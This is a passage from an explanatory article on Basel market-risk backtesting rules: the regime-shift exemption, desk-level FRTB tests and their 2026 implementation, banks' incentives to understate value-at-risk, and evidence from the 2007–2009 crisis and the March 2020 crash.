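The Basel Committee allowed one exemption, for what it called a major regime shift, a sudden and lasting change in how much prices move or in how they move together. Suppose a bank's model is sound until the volatility of its markets doubles overnight, while its VaR, which comes from the past year's data, stays the same. If gains and losses follow a bell curve, losses will now exceed the VaR on about 12% of days, and the bank can expect its tenth exception after about 80 trading days.

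Since all these exceptions have one cause, the Committee let the supervisor leave the multiplier unchanged and require the bank to take account of the change as quickly as it could while following its normal procedures for updating the model. Keeping to those procedures prevents a bank from hastily adjusting its model to produce whatever figure suits it. The Committee insisted that supervisors use the exemption only in the most extraordinary circumstances, and said it remained committed to an automatic increase in the red zone.

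The exemption is hard to apply because a regime shift is easiest to recognise afterwards. After 30 days of high volatility, neither the bank nor the supervisor knows whether the markets have changed permanently or will calm down next week. A model that keeps producing exceptions for 80 days after a change has had time to incorporate some of them, so the bank's case for the exemption weakens as it continues to rely on it.

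In the present standard, the exemption now covers trading desks at several banks whose accurate models produce many exceptions at once, such as during severe cross-border stress. The supervisor may let those desks keep using their models while the banks update them. As written, the exemption protects a desk from losing its model, but it doesn't mention the bank-wide multiplier. In the red zone, the supervisor "will automatically increase" the multiplier or may disallow the model. Requiring trouble at several banks makes the exemption harder to abuse, because a single bank can no longer claim that the markets changed only for it.

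### Losing the model one desk at a time

A trading desk is a group of traders who run one line of business, such as government bonds or currency options. Under the present standard, each desk that uses a model has to pass two tests of its own, and a desk that fails either one must move to the standardised approach.

One is a backtest of the desk's one-day VaR at 99% and at 97.5%. If the desk has more than 12 exceptions at 99% or more than 30 at 97.5% in twelve months, the bank must use the standardised approach for all of the desk's positions. An accurate model would average 2.5 exceptions at 99% and 6.25 at 97.5%, so both limits are 4.8 times the expected number.

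These limits are much looser than the bank-wide zones. By the Committee's probabilities, a desk model with 97% coverage has more than 12 exceptions in only about 4% of years, and one with 95% coverage in about 48%. If daily results follow a bell curve, a desk's VaR has to be about 28% too low to average 12 exceptions a year at the 99% level, and about 40% too low to average 30 at the 97.5% level, so a desk will usually breach the 99% limit first. The loose limits make sense because a bank with 50 desks and a limit of five would lose about five accurate models a year to bad luck, and losing a model is a heavier penalty than a 13% rise in capital.

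The other test is profit-and-loss attribution. Banks often use two systems to value the same positions. The traders' system is as precise as possible, while the risk model uses simpler formulas so that it can run hundreds of scenarios. For example, the risk model might assume that an option's price moves in a straight line with the share price, which is a decent approximation for small moves but a bad one for large moves. The risk model might also leave out some of the prices that matter to the desk.

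For each of the past 250 days, the bank calculates the profit or loss that each system gives for the previous evening's positions. If the risk model is a fair simplification, the two results should be close. A backtest relies mostly on the handful of days with very large losses, but this comparison uses every day of the year, so it can reveal a poor model before the exceptions accumulate.

The Committee chose two measures of how closely the results from the traders' system and the risk model match. The Spearman correlation ranks the 250 days from worst to best in each system and measures how well the two rankings agree, with 1 for perfect agreement. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic compares how often each system's results fall below a given level. If the traders' system shows a loss of more than $1 million on 40 days and the risk model shows one on 15, the difference is 25 days out of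 250, or 0.10. The KS statistic is the largest such difference at any level of profit or loss.

A desk is in the green zone of this test if its correlation is above 0.80 and its KS statistic is below 0.09. It is in the red zone, and loses its model, if the correlation is below 0.70 or the KS statistic is above 0.12. Any other desk is in the amber zone and keeps its model, but the bank faces a capital surcharge.

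The bank can't improve its score by changing the traders' figures to match the model. It may, however, use the traders' market data in the risk model's calculation, but only if it documents and justifies this to the supervisor. This helps, for example, when a desk in Tokyo and a risk department in London record prices at different hours.

The two measures react to different faults and can give odd results. If the risk model halves every gain and loss, the rankings agree perfectly, but with bell-curve results the KS statistic is about 0.16, which puts the desk in the red zone. If the model makes every gain and loss a fifth too small, the KS statistic is about 0.05 and the desk stays green. The model's VaR then covers about 97% of days, so the desk will probably pass its backtest as well.

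A desk can fail the correlation test even if its model is no worse than before. Suppose a desk's daily result typically varies by $1 million, and its risk model's figure differs from that result by a random $50,000 or so because of small discrepancies in the data. The rankings agree almost perfectly. If the desk then hedges nearly all its risk, so that its result varies by only $50,000 a day, the same discrepancies reduce the correlation to about 0.69. The desk loses its model, although its potential losses are much smaller than before.

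A desk that has lost its model can get it back only if it is in the green zone of the attribution test and has met the backtesting limits over the past 12 months. A correlation of 0.75 is therefore enough for a desk to keep its model, but not to regain one it has lost. A desk that had 13 exceptions in one month must wait about a year for them to drop out of the count, however quickly the bank repairs the model.

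When one desk loses its model, the others can lose theirs too. At least 10% of a bank's total market-risk requirement must come from desks that pass both tests, and the bank checks this every quarter. Suppose a bank's requirement is $100 million, including $8 million and $5 million from two desks that use models. If the larger desk fails and its requirement rises to $12 million under the standardised approach, the total becomes $104 million. The remaining desk's $5 million is less than 5% of that, so the bank can no longer use a model for any desk, including the one that passed every test.

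### Disallowing the model altogether

A supervisor can also withdraw a whole bank's permission to use its model. The 1996 framework mentions this option for severe problems with the model's basic integrity. The current standard repeats it and adds that the supervisor may disallow the model of any bank in the red zone instead of raising the multiplier.

No number of bank-wide exceptions automatically revokes a bank's model. A bank with ten exceptions and a bank with 30 face the same automatic increase in the multiplier, and the supervisor decides on anything further. A single desk, however, loses the use of its model at the thirteenth exception unless the supervisor grants the exemption for market-wide stress. The Committee thus left more to the supervisor's judgement where losing the model would affect the whole bank.

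A bank that loses permission to use its model must provide a year of backtest and attribution test results to regain approval. It therefore has to keep running the model, and paying for the staff and data, while getting no capital benefit from it.

### Where the rules apply in late 2026

The desk-level rules are part of the Committee's 2016 and 2019 reforms, known as the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB). Canada and Japan have put the reforms into force. The EU, the UK and the US have not yet done so for banks that use models, so those banks remain under the older bank-wide rules.

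The EU postponed the rules twice, from 2025 to 2026 and then to 1 January 2027. In June 2026 it kept that date but softened the rules for three years, until the end of 2029. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), banks will still calculate the attribution test, but a desk that fails it can keep its model. The Commission explained that several desks had struggled to pass the test, not necessarily because of their models, and that other jurisdictions had also made it non-binding. According to Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards*, member states and the European Parliament had six months to veto the measure.

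The Commission's list of changes does not alter backtesting or the plus factors. But it lets a bank that would need more capital under the new rules scale its requirement down to the old level, using a bank-specific multiplier that it recalculates every three months. If a bank that takes this option used a model under the old rules, the older plus factors will in effect still determine its penalty for exceptions, because the old requirement caps the new one.

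The UK will apply the new standardised approach from 1 January 2027 and the new rules for models a year later. HM Treasury's *Applying the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 model of regulation* proposed a transitional arrangement for banks that use models during that year. The UK's final rules made the attribution test non-binding for the first year. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK bank supervisor, proposed extending this period to three years in *CP9/26* (2026), a consultation that closed on 18 September. Banks would continue to report their results, and supervisors could still act if they had serious concerns about a model.

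The same consultation addressed a flaw that can reward a bank when one of its desks loses permission to use a model. Under the UK's final rules, a bank adds the requirement for its model desks to the standardised requirement for all the others. If it has only a few model desks, gains on those desks do not offset losses elsewhere, and its total can be higher than under the standardised approach alone. In that case, the bank's capital requirement would fall if a model desk failed its tests. The Prudential Regulation Authority proposed to change the calculation to preserve the offset.

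On 19 March 2026, US regulators published a new proposal that had no deadline, which makes it hard for risk teams to get money for the work (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). The proposal keeps models, and Isda, a trade body for the derivatives industry, estimated that it cut the capital impact of the models approach by 59% (Bautzer, 2026, *US regulators cut FRTB's IMA capital hit by 59%, Isda finds*). Market-risk experts told Wilkes (2026), in *PRA struggles to follow Fed's FRTB modelling moves*, that small differences in the US rules together give US banks a stronger incentive to use models than UK banks have.

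Few banks seem to want a model on the new terms. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that a "surprisingly small number of firms" had been planning to use one. Bank of Montreal and UBS, already under the new rules, both chose the standardised approach (Wood, 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*). The EU's temporary relief has done little to change this (Bautzer, 2026, *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*). In early December the Commission was still working on permanent reforms (Wilkes, 2026, *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*). A bank that uses the standardised approach for every desk has no model for a supervisor to take away, and its capital does not depend on how many exceptions it has.

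## What the ladder rewards and deters

A bank that understates its VaR lowers its capital requirement at once, while the higher multiplier comes later, if at all. If capital is all the bank cares about, it has reason to report honestly only when the expected rise in the multiplier outweighs the saving, which depends on how far it would understate its risk.

### The price of a low VaR

Let V be a bank's true ten-day VaR, and suppose the bank reports a fraction s of it. Under the 1996 multipliers, the capital it can expect to hold is

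expected capital = (3 + expected plus factor) × s × V

A smaller s lowers the requirement directly, but it also raises the expected plus factor, because more losses exceed the reported figure. Suppose daily results follow a bell curve. An honest 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations from the average, so a bank that reports 85% of it reports a VaR of only 1.98 standard deviations. Losses exceed that on 2.4% of days, or about six times a year. Weighting the plus factors by the binomial probability of each number of exceptions gives an expected plus factor of 0.45. Expected capital is therefore 3.45 × 0.85V, or 2.94V.

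An honest bank can expect to hold 3.05V, slightly more than three times its VaR, because even an accurate model sometimes reaches five exceptions. The last column of the table gives the figures for the example bank, whose true ten-day VaR is $31.6 million.

| Share of true VaR reported | Exceptions expected in a year | Chance of red zone | Expected multiplier | Expected capital | Example bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
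| 100% | 2.5 | 0.03% | 3.05 | 3.05V | $96.4 million |
| 95% | 3.4 | 0.2% | 3.13 | 2.97V | $93.9 million |
| 90% | 4.5 | 1.7% | 3.26 | 2.94V | $92.8 million |
| 85% | 6.0 | 8% | 3.45 | 2.94V | $92.9 million |
| 80% | 7.8 | 26% | 3.67 | 2.93V | $92.8 million |
| 70% | 12.9 | 84% | 3.95 | 2.77V | $87.5 million |
| 50% | 30.6 | almost 100% | 4.00 | 2.00V | $63.2 million |

The multiplier almost cancels the capital a bank saves by slightly understating its VaR. A bank that understates it by 10%, 15% or 20% saves less than 4% of its capital. But because the multiplier stops rising at four, once a bank is nearly certain to have ten exceptions, any further cut to its reported VaR reduces its capital in the same proportion. A bank that reports half its true VaR is in the red zone every year and pays the highest multiplier, yet still holds a third less capital than an honest bank.

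Fat tails also make small understatements more profitable. If daily results follow Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a bank that reports 85% of its VaR has about 4.2 exceptions a year, compared with six under a normal distribution. Its expected capital is then about 2.73V, 10% less than if it reported its full VaR.

### When the penalty arrives

The table describes a bank that has been understating its VaR for at least a year. A bank that has just started understating it does better, because the count of exceptions takes time to build up.

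Suppose the example bank has gone a year without an exception and then begins to report 85% of its true VaR. At the first quarterly review it will probably have one or two exceptions, too few to raise its multiplier. Its expected multiplier over the four quarters of that year is 3.00, 3.01, 3.09 and 3.26, and it holds on average about $12 million (about 13%) less capital than an honest bank with the same clean record. If it then goes back to honest reporting, the exceptions from that year keep its multiplier up for a while, and it holds about $7.5 million more than an honest bank in the following year.

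The bank has in effect borrowed capital from its future self and repaid about three-fifths of it. This gain is modest for a bank with plenty of capital, but it may be very valuable to one that is short of capital this year and expects to be better capitalized next year.

The 250-day window also weakens the incentive for a bank with many exceptions to avoid more. If a bank has ten exceptions in January, it will face the highest multiplier for about a year whatever it does next. More exceptions in March can prolong that period but can't raise the multiplier, so the bank can cut its reported VaR immediately and face no added penalty until the January exceptions drop out of the count.

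### Costs outside the formula

Very few banks would choose to report half their true VaR, because they could not explain thirty exceptions in a year. The supervisor could disallow the model, and that threat has to deter such underreporting because the multiplier can't.

How likely withdrawal must be to deter understatement depends on how much capital the bank would need without its model. Suppose the standardised approach would require $140 million from the example bank, about $44 million more than honest use of its model. Reporting half its VaR saves $33 million. If the supervisor would withdraw permission for a year, the bank gains from a year of understatement unless it thinks the chance of withdrawal is above about 75%. If it would lose the model for two years, the threshold falls to about 38%. A supervisor known to be reluctant to withdraw permission therefore will not deter the largest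 understatements, even if every lower rung works perfectly.

The newer rules for trading desks make this threat more believable, because nobody has to decide to punish the bank. A desk that reported half its true VaR would on average reach its thirteenth exception, and lose permission to use its model, after about 106 trading days, or five months.

Smaller deterrents begin earlier. A bank in the yellow zone must explain its exceptions to its supervisor, which takes staff time. Large banks also disclose their exceptions to investors, who may conclude that the bank doesn't understand its own risks. But disclosure can also encourage a bank to understate its risk, because banks publish their VaR too, and a low VaR makes a bank look safe until losses occur.

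### What economists have concluded about the penalties

As early as 1996, a speaker in the debate recorded in *Panel Discussion* warned that capital rules might lead banks to develop one set of models for managing risk and another for regulators. The speaker added that a rigid formula also creates incentive problems, which are not necessarily smaller.

Lucas (2001), in *Evaluating the Basle Guidelines for Backtesting Banks' Internal Risk Management Models*, used a simplified version of the 1996 rules and concluded that banks were prone to under-report risk and that aligning their incentives with the supervisor's would take a much stricter scale of penalties. The paper also checks how sensitive this result is to the bank's planning horizon, its attitude to risk, how much it values the present over the future, and the distribution of returns. The working version, *Testing backtesting* (Lucas,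 1998), treated required capital as a cost because the bank could have used the money elsewhere, and found that banks generally had a strong incentive to choose models that understated VaR.

*It Pays to Violate* compares the capital charges that five widely used volatility models would have produced under various assumptions about the distribution of returns. The forecasts with the lowest charges were ones that led to too many exceptions. A bank could therefore end up with a low VaR without intending to mislead anyone, by comparing respectable models and keeping the one with the lowest capital charge.

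Cuoco and Liu's *An analysis of VaR-based capital requirements* is more favourable. It models a bank that chooses its investments and its reported VaR together and adjusts both over time. It finds that capital requirements based on self-reported VaR, combined with backtesting, can be very effective, both in restraining the bank's risk-taking and in getting it to reveal its risk. The difference from Lucas matters because a higher multiplier raises the cost of a fixed portfolio and also limits how much the bank can trade in future. A bank that expects to make money from trading therefore has a reason to protect its ability to trade.

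The theory also gives a condition that a good scale of penalties should meet. In the model of Sizova (2022), in *Banks’ Next Top Model*, a bank reports the probability ω that its investment will fail. The regulator sets a capital requirement K that rises with the reported risk, and a penalty T that the bank pays if the investment does fail. If the bank is indifferent to risk for its own sake, it reports truthfully only when

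K′(ω) = −ω × T′(ω)

A bank weighs the extra capital it must hold if it admits to slightly more risk against the resulting fall in its expected penalty. Suppose a bank with a 10% chance of failure can save $4 million of capital by reporting a slightly lower risk. To cancel that saving, the lower report must carry a penalty $40 million larger, since the bank has only a one-in-ten chance of paying it. The heaviest penalties should therefore fall on banks that reported the lowest risk and then failed.

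The Basel scale meets this condition only over part of its range. The plus factor multiplies the VaR the bank reported, so understating VaR reduces the amount being multiplied. In the worked example, the expected penalty is 0.05V for an honest bank, rises to about 0.67V for a bank that reports 70% of its VaR, and falls to 0.50V for a bank that reports half.

Sizova also finds that the best penalties are lower for more risk-averse banks, and concludes that the actual scale would be right only for banks more cautious than those in her data. The data cover 17 banks in the US, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2019, and include their announcements of model changes. Banks with more past exceptions were less likely to report switching to a model that implied higher capital. After the US changed its market-risk rules in 2013, under-reporting among US banks rose by 50% and the risk they reported fell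 by 35%.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The 2013 rules also required banks to leave fees out of their backtesting results, which would produce more exceptions even if no bank changed how it measured risk. Sizova's statistical method assumes that supervisors can disallow a model only for its number of exceptions, whereas the Basel framework also mentions severe problems with the model's integrity. She argues that the newer Basel rules weaken deterrence further by halving the largest plus factor from 1 to 0.5, but the base multiplier has also halved, so the largest increase is still a third of the base.

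### Letting the bank name its own limit

In the 1990s, the economists Paul Kupiec and James O'Brien proposed a scheme called pre-commitment, in which the supervisor would not need to approve a model. The bank would name its maximum trading loss over a set period, such as a quarter. That figure would become its capital requirement, and the bank would face a penalty if its losses exceeded it.

The size of the penalty then determines how cautious the bank is. Suppose a dollar of capital costs the bank r for the quarter, and it pays a fine of f for each dollar of loss beyond its commitment. Committing one more dollar costs r and saves f whenever the loss exceeds the commitment. The bank should raise its commitment until the two are equal in expectation, which happens when

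chance of exceeding the commitment = r ÷ f

If capital costs 2% a quarter and the fine is $2 for each dollar of loss above the bank's commitment, the bank will choose a commitment that it expects its losses to exceed in 1% of quarters. The regulator gets its 99% standard without knowing anything about the bank's portfolio. Unlike the Basel plus factor, the fine grows with the size of the excess loss.

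However, the regulator has to know the bank's cost of capital, which changes. If it rises to 6% a quarter because investors have become nervous, the same bank facing the same fine will choose a commitment it expects to exceed in 3% of quarters. The bank therefore becomes less cautious when capital is scarce. A large fine also does little to deter a bank that is close to failure, because its shareholders can't lose more than they have invested. Collecting the fine takes money from a bank that has just lost more than it planned for.

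Pre-commitment also produces very little evidence. A bank that keeps to the 99% standard breaks its commitment about once in 25 years, so a supervisor would wait a long time to find out whether a bank that looked careful was careful or just lucky. The Basel Committee's daily count gives banks a weaker incentive to get the figure right, but it produces 250 results a year.

### Evidence from banks short of capital

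Both schemes should deter least when a bank badly needs capital. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) tested this in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, using data from the public filings of 16 large commercial banks in the US, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. For each of 497 bank-quarters, they recorded the number of exceptions and the bank's equity as a share of its assets at the start of the quarter.

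The study counted exceptions, the days when a bank's loss exceeds its reported VaR, because the VaR alone can't show whether the bank is honest. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, but its losses should still exceed that VaR on one day in a hundred. If exceptions become more frequent after a bank's equity falls, its reported VaR has become too low relative to its risk.

When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, compared with a quarterly average of 0.54. That is a large fall in equity, for example from 6% of assets to about 3.7%. The calculation compares each bank with its own average and removes effects common to all the banks in a quarter, so permanently bad models and market-wide shocks can't explain the result. Begley and colleagues estimated that the increase in exceptions corresponds to reporting a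 VaR about 20% too low.

A 20% understatement immediately saves a fifth of the requirement, although the table above shows that it saves very little once the count of exceptions has caught up. The average requirement for these banks in 2008 was about $1.7 billion, so a fifth was more than $300 million, at a time when raising equity was difficult and expensive. The effect of low equity was almost twice as large after a bank's share price had fallen by 5% or more in the previous quarter, and more than twice as large among banks with big trading businesses. In the quarter after Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, a bank with equity one standard deviation lower had 4.35 more exceptions.

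Begley and colleagues then looked at the boundary between the green and yellow zones. The fifth exception adds 0.40 to the multiplier and brings the extra scrutiny, while each of the next five adds only 0.10 or 0.15. A bank already under scrutiny has less to lose from another exception. If banks respond to these incentives, they should be more careful below the boundary than above it.

The study sorted banks by their exceptions over the previous three quarters, allowing for about one more in the next. Banks with up to three exceptions could expect to stay green, and they averaged 0.28 exceptions in the following quarter. Banks with four to eight could expect to be yellow, and they averaged 2.38. Among banks closer to the boundary, with two to seven exceptions, the averages were 0.50 for those that could expect green and 2.48 for those that could expect yellow. Low equity also had a larger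 effect on banks that could expect to be yellow.

The yellow group contains only 24 observations, though, and a bank with six recent exceptions probably has a worse model than a bank with two, or trades in a more turbulent market. Begley and colleagues answered that model quality has no reason to change abruptly between three exceptions and four, and they found no similar pattern when they moved the boundary. This makes poor models less likely to explain the whole difference, but there are too few cases to rule that out.

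A similar doubt applies to the main result. When volatility rises, a bank can make large losses that reduce its equity. If its model is slow to react, it may also have more exceptions in the next quarter. The data would look the same if the bank were trying to save capital. Bank of America, for example, updated the historical data in its VaR model only once a quarter until early 2008, when it moved to weekly updates. The result holds when the study leaves out 2007, the year when models had the least time to adjust, and when it controls for each bank's recent exceptions. But when the study leaves out the whole crisis period, from mid-2007 to the end of 2009, and compares banks with their own averages, the effect is no longer distinguishable from zero.

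The most direct evidence of intent comes from the level of VaR. A model that learns from past prices should give a higher VaR after markets have been volatile. Begley and colleagues found that this link was weaker at banks with low equity, as it would be if those banks used their freedom to choose data periods and volatility assumptions to keep VaR down. The result is only marginally significant (p = 0.08).

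Lending allows a cleaner comparison, because several banks often share a loan to the same borrower and each estimates the risk itself. In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loans, especially large, risky and opaque ones. Their estimates also explained less of the interest rate, so they seem to have contained less information. These results concern credit risk, which has no daily count of exceptions, but they can't be explained by weak banks holding different assets.

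Begley and colleagues suggested making the penalty depend on how scarce capital is, both at the bank and across the banking sector, because a bank profits if it saves capital in a crisis and pays it back in calmer times. They also suggested comparing each bank's exceptions with the average for other banks in the same quarter, to help distinguish a bank that under-reports its risk from one whose model failed along with everyone else's.

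### Why most banks reported too much

In most years, the banks in the same study erred in the opposite direction and had too few exceptions. An accurate model should average 0.63 exceptions in a quarter of 63 trading days. The banks averaged 0.09 from 2002 to 2006 and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013. If daily profits and losses followed a bell curve, 0.09 exceptions a quarter would correspond to a VaR about 28% too high. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) and other studies of the period before the crisis also found VaRs that were too high.

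Part of the gap comes from fees, which raised banks' daily results without affecting their VaR. Banks may also have been slow to lower their VaR when markets became calmer. But some may have preferred a high VaR, and Begley and colleagues suggested that this was partly to stay out of the yellow zone.

Capital requirements alone wouldn't justify over-reporting VaR. If a bank reports 110% of its true VaR, its chance of reaching the yellow zone in a given year falls from 10.8% to about 1.1%, but it has to hold about 8% more capital. Over-reporting makes sense only if the bank has capital to spare or strongly wants to avoid a conversation with its supervisor. Both are plausible for a profitable bank in a calm market. A risk manager may also prefer to tie up some capital the bank may not need than risk having to explain a fifth exception to the board.

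The same bank can therefore over-report for years and under-report when its equity runs low. The Basel count gives it no reason to correct a VaR that is too high, and the high figure obscures how well the model is working. If a bank's VaR is 28% too high, its risk can grow by 28% before exceptions become more common than they should be. Its supervisor would see a clean record throughout and couldn't tell whether the model had responded to the increase.

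## What happened in 2007–2009 and March 2020

### Clean records before the crisis

Until the middle of 2007, supervisors of the largest US banks saw clean records of this kind. O'Brien and Szerszen studied the daily VaRs and trading results that five of these banks had given the Federal Reserve from the early 2000s through the crisis. To keep the banks anonymous, they replaced the names with numbers and divided each bank's figures by the typical variation in its daily results. They split the data at June 2007, around the time the market for mortgage securities first broke down.

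Four of the banks have long enough records for the earlier period. Two had no exceptions, one had exceptions on 0.1% of days and one on 0.4%. Their average VaRs were 1.8 to 3.5 times the loss they actually exceeded on 1% of days. The models contained some information, because at three of the four banks a higher VaR clearly tended to come before a day with a larger gain or loss. But the VaRs were far too high for the results the banks were reporting.

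Much of this is because banks then included fees, commissions and interest in the results they compared with VaR. Before June 2007, the four banks lost money on only 8% to 17% of days, whereas a bank whose results came only from price changes would lose money on about half.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of how far fees could explain the banks' high VaR. Bank 1 made 0.56 units on an average day, and on 1% of days it lost more than 0.80. If all of its average profit had been steady fee income, its positions alone would have lost more than 1.36 on those days, and its average VaR of 1.46 would have been only 8% too high. The same calculation gives 8% for bank 3, 14% for bank 2 and 27% for bank 4. Some of the average profit must have come from trading gains, so the true excess was larger. Even so, the banks probably had a much thinner margin for error than it appeared from their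 records.

Jeremy Berkowitz and James O'Brien (2002) had found the same pattern at six large US banks from 1998 to 2000. The banks' VaRs were generally too high, and the exceptions were bunched in the turmoil after Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998. A simple statistical model that used only each bank's past profits and losses, not its positions, was at least as accurate as the bank's own system.

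### The same banks after June 2007

After June 2007, all five banks in O'Brien and Szerszen's study had too many exceptions. The table uses their figures. A ratio of 1 means the average VaR equalled the loss the bank exceeded on 1% of days. Bank 5 has too short a record for the earlier period.

| Bank | Average VaR ÷ 1% loss, before | Average VaR ÷ 1% loss, after | Days with an exception, before | Days with an exception, after | Exceptions in 250 days at the later rate |
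|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.4% | 4.0% | 10 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 0.08 | none | 10.0% | 25 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.1% | 3.4% | 8 or 9 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.3 | none | 5.1% | 13 |
| 5 | – | 0.5 | – | 2.7% | 7 |

A year at these rates would put banks 3 and 5 in the yellow zone and the others in the red. The two banks with no exceptions before the crisis had the most during it, so a supervisor who ranked the banks by their past counts would have had them in almost the reverse order.

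The largest losses far exceeded what the multiplier could cover. On its worst day, bank 2 lost 26.5 units more than its VaR, which averaged 0.69 during the crisis. A one-day VaR of 0.69 corresponds to a ten-day VaR of about 2.2, so even the maximum multiplier of four would give a VaR-based requirement of about 8.7. The bank lost about three times that amount in one day, which counted as one exception.

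The main fault was that the banks' models adapted too slowly. They used between one and five years of past prices, with an average of three, and their market data were about a month out of date on average. In the crisis, the size of the banks' daily gains and losses could change completely within days, but more than three-quarters of the variation in their VaRs took longer than three months to appear. The average VaR rose only gradually until late 2008, even though results had become much more volatile in the summer of 2007.

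O'Brien and Szerszen compared the banks' VaRs with those from a GARCH model, a standard statistical method that raises its volatility forecast immediately after a large gain or loss. They fitted it to each bank's own past results. The GARCH model had about the right number of exceptions before the crisis. During the crisis it had fewer than the banks' models, with no significant clustering, so banks could have done better with a method that was already well known. But it tended to overreact to a single bad day, and it still had too many exceptions in the crisis, so any model of this type would have had part of the same problem.

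Over the whole period, from the early 2000s through the crisis, four of the five banks had exception rates statistically indistinguishable from 1%, because years with almost no exceptions offset months with far too many. A longer record can therefore make a model look accurate even if it overstates risk in calm markets and greatly understates it in turbulent ones.

### UBS, Credit Suisse and their supervisor

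The trade publication Risk.net collected banks' exceptions for the third quarter of 2007 in *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*. UBS reported 16 exceptions at the 99% level, its first since 1998, and Credit Suisse reported seven, after two in the first half of the year. At the 95% level, where an accurate model should produce about three exceptions a quarter, Bear Stearns reported ten, Goldman Sachs five and Lehman Brothers three.

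UBS's clean record should already have raised doubts about its VaR, because an accurate model has practically no chance of going almost nine years without an exception. The Basel count did not require anyone to ask why there were none. The 16 exceptions then took UBS straight to the red zone in one quarter, so its supervisor never had the chance to question the model in the yellow zone. Credit Suisse, with at least nine exceptions in the previous 250 days, was at the top of the yellow zone or already in the red zone.

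UBS wrote down about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, according to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008). About half of that came from "super senior" securities, the safest and highest-rated slices of bundled mortgage debt. UBS had about $50 billion of these before the crisis, and its managers regarded them as almost free of risk. The bank did not understand its exposure until August 2007. As late as May 2007, an internal paper from the business responsible proposed an expansion that would need much higher VaR limits.

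The Commission found no evidence that managers had knowingly put the bank at risk, or that risk controllers had deliberately ignored the danger. The people who built up the positions had relied on the strength of the bank's risk controls. UBS's own inquiry similarly found that the investment bank had depended on VaR to manage risk, which had proved "inappropriate", according to Risk.net's *UBS report lists failures in risk management*. Nine years without an exception probably made that reliance easier to justify.

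The Commission made UBS investigate itself, ran its own inquiry and supported the bank's plan to repair its risk management. It also acknowledged that supervisors had failed to see the danger in time. It gave UBS its detailed findings in a confidential report, and the public version is a short summary. Supervisors generally keep their decisions about individual banks' models private, so there is little public evidence of how they used the multiplier during the crisis.

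Credit Suisse's *Form 6-K* (2009), which contains its risk report for the end of 2008, shows that the Swiss supervisor FINMA, which replaced the Commission in 2009, applied higher multipliers to banks with more than ten exceptions, the point where the Basel scale stops. For Credit Suisse, this added CHF 18.0 billion to the CHF 39.9 billion of risk-weighted assets that the Basel rules gave for market risk.

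If the whole model-based part of that figure, CHF 38.1 billion, rose in proportion to the multiplier, the addition had the same effect as raising the multiplier from 4 to about 5.9. The Committee's bell-curve calculation, extended past ten exceptions, gives a multiplier of 5.9 at about 30 exceptions a year.

The minimum capital requirement was 8% of risk-weighted assets, so the addition raised Credit Suisse's required capital by about CHF 1.4 billion, out of a total requirement of CHF 24.1 billion. The bank held almost twice that total. In the worst crisis since the graduated penalties began, its supervisor extended the scale of penalties but let the bank keep using its VaR model and continued to approve improvements to it.

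These banks' records also show the limits of exception counts. Lehman had three exceptions, the number an accurate 95% VaR should produce, and it collapsed a year later. Risk.net's *Exceptions to the rule* concluded that the crisis had shown exceptions cannot be used to predict a bank's failure or distress. That is a fair criticism of using them that way, because the count tests only the bank's forecast of daily trading losses. A bank can forecast those accurately and still run out of money because its lenders stop renewing their loans.

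### Fifty-seven exceptions in one quarter

The next severe test came when markets crashed at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), by Federal Reserve staff, describes the US experience using data that 25 banks supplied voluntarily. In the first quarter of 2020, the nine most systemically important banks in the sample had 57 exceptions, an average of 6.3 each. An accurate model should produce about 0.6 in a quarter.

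US rules count exceptions against hypothetical profit and loss only. Hypothetical losses on the days with exceptions came to about $6.3 billion. Several markets contributed to the 57 exceptions. Losses on corporate debt contributed to 50 of them, losses on interest-rate products to 32 and losses on shares to 20.

To find out whether the models were at fault, Abboud and colleagues tested six simple VaR models on a portfolio split equally among US shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. They varied how quickly each model received new data and how often it updated its estimates of how strongly volatility responds to recent price moves.

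| VaR model | Exceptions, first quarter of 2020 |
|---|---|
| GARCH, current data, settings updated daily | 6 |
| GARCH, current data, settings updated every two weeks | 6 |
| GARCH, current data, settings from 2019 | 9 |
| Historical price changes, current data | 9 |
| Historical price changes, data a week late | 9 |
| GARCH, data a week late, settings from 2019 | 11 |
| Average of the nine banks' own models and portfolios | 6.3 |

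Even the best of these models had six exceptions, so Abboud and colleagues concluded that unusual markets, rather than serious faults in the banks' models, were the main cause. Market behaviour had also changed in a way that no model could have learned from earlier data. A GARCH model forecasts tomorrow's volatility from the size of today's surprise and from today's volatility. The weight on today's surprise was 0.29 in data up to 6 March and 0.39 in data up to 28 March. Suppose the model expects a typical daily move of 1% and the market falls by 4%. The model would then expect a typical move the next day of about 2.3% with the earlier weights and about 2.6% with the later ones. A model using the earlier weights would therefore set its VaR about 14% too low, even though it reacted immediately.

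The comparison has weaknesses, some of which the note acknowledges. The banks' portfolios were far more complicated than an equal mix of three indices, so similar numbers of exceptions do not prove that the models were equally good. Banks also tend to set their VaR high in normal times, as the pre-2007 record shows, and this may have reduced their exceptions in March. Chris Anderson, who co-wrote the note, had found in separate work with Dennis Mawhirter that the VaR models of banks' trading desks were slow to adjust to new information during the crash.

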